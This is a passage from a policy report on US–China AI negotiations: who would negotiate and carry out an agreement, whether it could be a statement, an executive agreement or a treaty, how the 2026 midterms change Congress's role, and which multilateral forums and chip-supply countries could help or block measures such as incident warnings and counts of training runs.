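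The accusation could still badly damage the talks. An American official who believes that Chinese laboratories copy whatever they can reach will be reluctant to let engineers describe how they draw out a model's abilities in a test. The two governments would do better to treat distillation as a commercial dispute over intellectual property and keep it out of the incident channel. American companies can also do much to prevent distillation themselves by checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious patterns of use, neither of which needs Beijing's consent.

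### Who negotiates and who would carry out a deal

Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined Bessent for the 20 September talks on trade and AI (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng all negotiate tariffs, but others would do most of the work under an AI agreement.

| Task | United States | China | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Treasury secretary and trade representative | A vice premier | He Lifeng outranks the ministers involved; Bessent has to persuade cabinet colleagues |
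| Export controls | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Ministry of Commerce | Little |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | CAISI, with the NSA for cyber risks | State-backed institutes and their association | The Chinese association isn't a government regulator |
| Stopping a release | No federal body | Cyberspace Administration | Only China has the power, and uses it mainly over content |
| Receiving incident reports | State offices; no federal duty on AI companies | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | American reports go to states, which don't conduct foreign policy |
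| Military limits | Defense Department | Central Military Commission | Neither answers to the trade negotiators |

CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so a Chinese laboratory that discussed its testing methods with CAISI would be talking to the department that decides whether it can rent chips. The two offices have separate jobs, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust that the information would stay within CAISI. A written promise not to share it might help, although the American government would find that promise hard to keep if the information revealed smuggling.

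Bessent's position has the same difficulty. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November rule, and Politico reported that Bessent pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Six days before the rule came out, he had spoken warmly of exchanging safety methods with China. He has influence over both subjects, so he could offer a real concession on chips in return for one on reporting, but his Chinese counterparts also see him as the person who cut off their companies' computing power.

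The negotiators could at least appoint a technical office on each side. Triolo suggested to VOA that staff for the incident channel could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the natural American choice. China's association of institutes has the expertise, but it can't order a company to hand over anything, so it would need an official from the Cyberspace Administration working alongside it.

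Better staffing would not remove the political limits. McGuire said at a panel discussion that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### Statement, executive agreement or treaty

A joint statement is the quickest form of agreement because the presidents can issue one without asking their legislatures. It has no legal force and a new president can ignore it, so it suits promises that each country has its own reasons to keep. Biden and Xi's shared position on nuclear weapons in 2024 was even less formal, with each government recording it in its own account of the meeting.

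In an executive agreement, the president binds the United States under international law without a Senate vote, though he must report the agreement to Congress. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1988 agreement on notices of missile launches both took this form, so it has a good record for exchanging warnings and information. It would suit an incident channel with deadlines or a twice-yearly exchange of training-run counts. But it can't give the president a domestic power he lacks. If American companies had no legal duty to report their training runs, Washington would be promising figures it could only ask companies for.

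A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did for the SALT I limits on missile launchers in 1972. Military limits allow less flexibility, because a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner". That law probably wouldn't cover rules for how ships and drones behave when they meet, but it would cover a binding cap on autonomous weapons. A joint slowdown would in practice need a treaty or a statute, because the government would have to forbid companies to do something that is now legal.

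China's procedure is much more predictable. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it doesn't reject what the party leadership has agreed. Chinese negotiators can therefore be fairly sure of delivering what they sign, and they know the Americans can't be. They also remember that Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after Barack Obama concluded it without a Senate vote.

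The midterm elections make some agreements harder and others a little easier. When the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, all unfinished bills lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, the Sanders–Casar bill and the Remote Access Security Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor and which officials have to testify. They could give CAISI the larger budget IFP wants, if Trump signs the bill. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans can block reporting or pre-release testing requirements they dislike.

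Democratic control does not mean softer policy on China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accuses the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep China from getting advanced chips, and Bloomberg reports that the Republican defeat strengthened calls for tighter measures. The new Congress might be more willing than the old one to support an agreement that restrained AI developers, but it would probably be less willing to support one that relaxed chip controls. Congress could also write the November rule into law, which would settle the doubt about BIS's authority and stop Bessent from offering to loosen the rule.

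### Two countries or many

Most of the sensitive measures have to begin between the two countries, because a government will not disclose its own secrets, or its rival's, in a meeting of 190 states. Other countries can contribute much on less secret subjects.

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel can't inspect a data centre or oblige anyone to act, but it could still be useful to Washington and Beijing, since its reports might supply neutral definitions of a "severe loss of control" or a "major risk" for the categories that Chinese officials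 want to agree on first.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It could help poorer countries train staff and use open-weight models safely, which many of them would welcome. Washington is very unlikely to accept rules from a body that its rival founded and hosts, so measures that need both countries should be negotiated in another forum.

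The network of national AI institutes, which does not include China, is much better suited to testing. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The simplest way to include China would be to invite the Chinese association to take part in one exercise on an open-weight model, without membership or access to the network's confidential work. Singapore would make a good host, as it belongs to the network and brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. However, BIS has just listed Singapore as one of five countries that pose a diversion risk, which may make it reluctant to help Washington.

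The Group of 20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Its members, including the United States and China, endorsed general AI principles in 2019. A leaders' summit is a poor place to negotiate a testing protocol, but Trump and Xi could use it to announce an agreement their officials had already negotiated.

| Measure | Where to begin | What others could add or block |
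|---|---|---|
| Counts of large training runs | Bilateral talks | Countries that host data centres could confirm or withhold the records |
| Testing methods and parallel tests | The two countries' institutes, then the network | British and Singaporean expertise; members could refuse to admit China |
| Incident warnings | The bilateral channel | Victims elsewhere could report attacks; they may want warnings in return |
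| Human control of nuclear weapons | The two presidents | Britain and France already make a wider promise; Russia could refuse to join |
| Encounters between drones | The two defence departments | Countries around the South China Sea could adopt the same signals |
| Joint slowdown | Bilateral talks, then a wider treaty | Any country with enough chips could undermine it |

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have more power over an agreement than their size suggests because of their place in the chip supply chain. They could help track new chips from the factory. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule. If their governments decided that American rules were harming them too much, both the controls and any agreement that relied on counting chips would weaken.

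Malaysia matters most for reporting, because Johor holds so much of the rented capacity. Its government could require data centres to record which customers use more than a certain number of chips, and could share the totals with both Washington and Beijing. It could also reasonably refuse, because neither government consulted it before drawing it into their dispute. If Malaysia cooperated, Chinese tenants might move. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks middlemen could lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan instead. An agreement that depends on host countries would therefore need a way to add new ones quickly.
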